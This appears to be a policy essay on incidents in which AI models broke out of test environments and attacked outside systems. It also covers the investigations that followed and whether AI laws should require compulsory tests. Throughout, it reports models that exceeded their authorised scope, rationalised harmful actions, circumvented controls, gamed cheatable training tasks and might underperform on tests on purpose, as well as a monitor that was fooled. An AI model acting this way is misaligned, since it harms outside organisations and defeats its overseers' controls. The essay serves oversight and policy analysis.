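According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. All four Claude incidents occurred in tests from one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to the outlet's earlier report that breaches at three AI companies involved a single vendor. When several developers buy tests from the same supplier, one faulty set-up can affect all of them. A framework that covers only a developer's own premises will not prevent this.

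Misconfiguration cannot explain every incident, though. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

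### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. According to Calvin, it also wrote to Congress that misconfiguration was the best explanation, and later backed away from that position. In September Anthropic published a longer analysis admitting that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning about where they were.

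The researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped on its own in the original run but carried on in most of the repeats, so the good outcome may have been luck.

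Anthropic concluded that two kinds of misalignment had contributed: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. Cruise's first account of its San Francisco crash was also incomplete, but Anthropic publicly corrected its own account and released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run.

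The company found no single root cause, but it suspects that flawed training played a part. Models learn partly by practising tasks for an automatic reward, and some tasks reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Researchers then trained a model, as an experiment, on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

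Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It has asked outside testers to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be wrong.

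These measures address the known failure well, but Anthropic's trial of new monitoring software had a worrying result. The software, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

### Investigators by invitation

METR agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

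Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already examined the OpenAI incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. The original plan was for two days, but METR (2026) explains that OpenAI invited them back twice, first so that it could answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then so that it could supply a more complete set. The investigation produced a detailed 91-page report, and Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was under no obligation to make that much public.

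No body comparable to the NTSB examined any of these incidents. METR and Redwood, unlike the NTSB, needed the company's consent. The UK institute, a public body, published its own findings, but it was investigating a test it had run itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI industry, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), but it is a consumer-protection and competition agency, not a specialist accident investigator.

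The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers look for the root causes of the worst ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The pressure on Boeing's in-house delegates is a good reason to take that objection seriously.

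### METR's verdict on the risk report

The strongest outside criticism of Anthropic's assessment came on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review for METR after reading the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

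Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

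The agreement matters less than the reason for it. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the argument for its safety weakens with each more capable release. Good safeguards could become the main basis for that argument, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not find the evidence for them strong enough. Similarly, a car limited to 25 mph may be safe even if it detects pedestrians poorly, but its maker would need a new safety argument before raising the limit.

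METR had also objected to part of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic was not required to act on either objection.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any role outside evaluators played. The act protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

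SB 53 thus makes a voluntary framework enforceable, but the company still writes it. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to publish every six months is much easier to break than a promise to work towards something. Calvin complains that Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended that document too as necessary for flexibility.

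Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control of a model that results in injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's test incidents do not seem to fit, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. There is a stronger case for including OpenAI's incident, because its models circumvented controls. To learn from near misses, a legislature would need a broader definition, such as one covering any unauthorised access to an outside system.

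New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

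Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles these laws but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require one. An auditor with access to internal records could discover an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which a published framework would not reveal. Audits that check only whether a company follows its own rules would not correct a weak rule.

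The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to withdraw it from the market. But the act sets no pass mark for evaluations, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

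The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

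The accord has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should, among other things, keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also names no common auditor or single testing method.

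On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

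| Measure | Publish | Report incidents | Outside audit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and risk summaries | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | Company chooses its tests and describes them |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework | Within 72 hours | No | No state test |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Framework | Yes | Annual, from 2028 | No state test |
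| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Summary of training data; most documents go to officials | Without undue delay | No | Company must evaluate the model; no pass mark |
| White House accord, voluntary | Process for internal controls, by 31 December 2026 | No | Company hires an auditor by the same date | Company monitors its models; no common test |

### Arguments for compulsory tests

The incidents are a good argument for outside tests. Anthropic has an elaborate framework and publishes a great deal, yet its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise in which the model received mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and the solution was out of bounds.

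After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Testers need few runs to find faults this common. By the formula used for Waymo's track tests, three runs give a 99 percent chance of seeing a fault at least once if it occurs in 80 percent of runs, and nine runs give a 96 percent chance if it occurs in 30 percent.

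Routine testing is much less efficient. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six involved a real break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 ordinary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A mandatory test that deliberately recreated the dangerous situation could therefore have been short and useful, if someone had thought of it beforehand.

Competition is another reason to make tests compulsory. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners for cyberdefence. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting. A legal duty would impose similar waits on competitors, so the careful company would lose less. Amodei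 has argued publicly that the government should have the power to block releases, but the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress seems less bold. Calvin thinks it would set an extremely high bar for using such a power and override much state law.

### Immature tests and other objections

The best objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Results can change with the order of the answer options or when multiple-choice questions become open-ended, so whether a system met a fixed threshold would depend partly on the test's format. Tests also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's saturated tests of research ability did.

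Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its risk report, raises the possibility that a model could underperform on purpose, for instance to improve its chances of release. In a hypothetical case, a model does something harmful in 30 percent of real situations but in only 1 percent of those it identifies as tests, and it identifies nine tests out of ten. Testers would measure a rate of 3.9 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30) and understate the danger almost eightfold. An AI model could acquire the ability to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test.

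Tests can also overstate the risk. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent figure might overstate what they would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification while attacking real systems, so testers can't simply discount the result.

These weaknesses are a stronger objection to a single compulsory score with a pass mark than to a duty to run specified tests and give the results to an official, who can ask how the results changed when the test format changed. Such a duty would resemble the UN's approach to automated cars, and qualified assessors would be just as hard to find.

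Compulsory tests also carry risks. All the Claude incidents happened during tests, with safeguards off, and each additional organisation that runs such tests could misconfigure a network. A law that required more of these tests would also need to require secure isolation, or it might cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. Delay also does harm, because a model that can find security weaknesses can help defenders fix them. Limited early access, such as Anthropic gave its partners, reduces that harm but does not remove it.

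### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A robotaxi's operational design domain specifies the kinds of road and weather in which it will drive, so an authority can test it in those conditions. A general-purpose agent has no such boundary. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and manage a company's accounts, and customers connect it to tools that the developer has never seen. A developer can forbid some uses, but testers cannot sample the permitted ones as they might sample cars cutting in on a motorway.

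Vehicles also have a natural measure of exposure, which is distance. Waymo can divide injuries by miles driven and compare the result with that of human drivers. For agents, incidents per task would mean little, because a task may last seconds or days and may involve a spelling mistake or a power station. The frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, and lawmakers cannot wait for enough of a record to accumulate to calculate how often these happen, since none exists yet.

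Timing differs as well. Type approval protects the public from products that companies sell, but OpenAI's incident mainly involved a model that it used only internally, and one of Anthropic's did too. A test just before release would have come too late. The Tempe crash is a closer parallel than the 737 MAX, because Uber's prototype was also still in development. The equivalent of a road-test permit for AI agents would be a containment check before a developer runs a powerful model with its safeguards off.

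Recalls also work differently for AI models. Tesla could update two million cars because it still had remote access to their software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it even faster. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and modify. They cannot recall those copies, so if they discover a dangerous fault after publication, the faulty copies may remain in use indefinitely.
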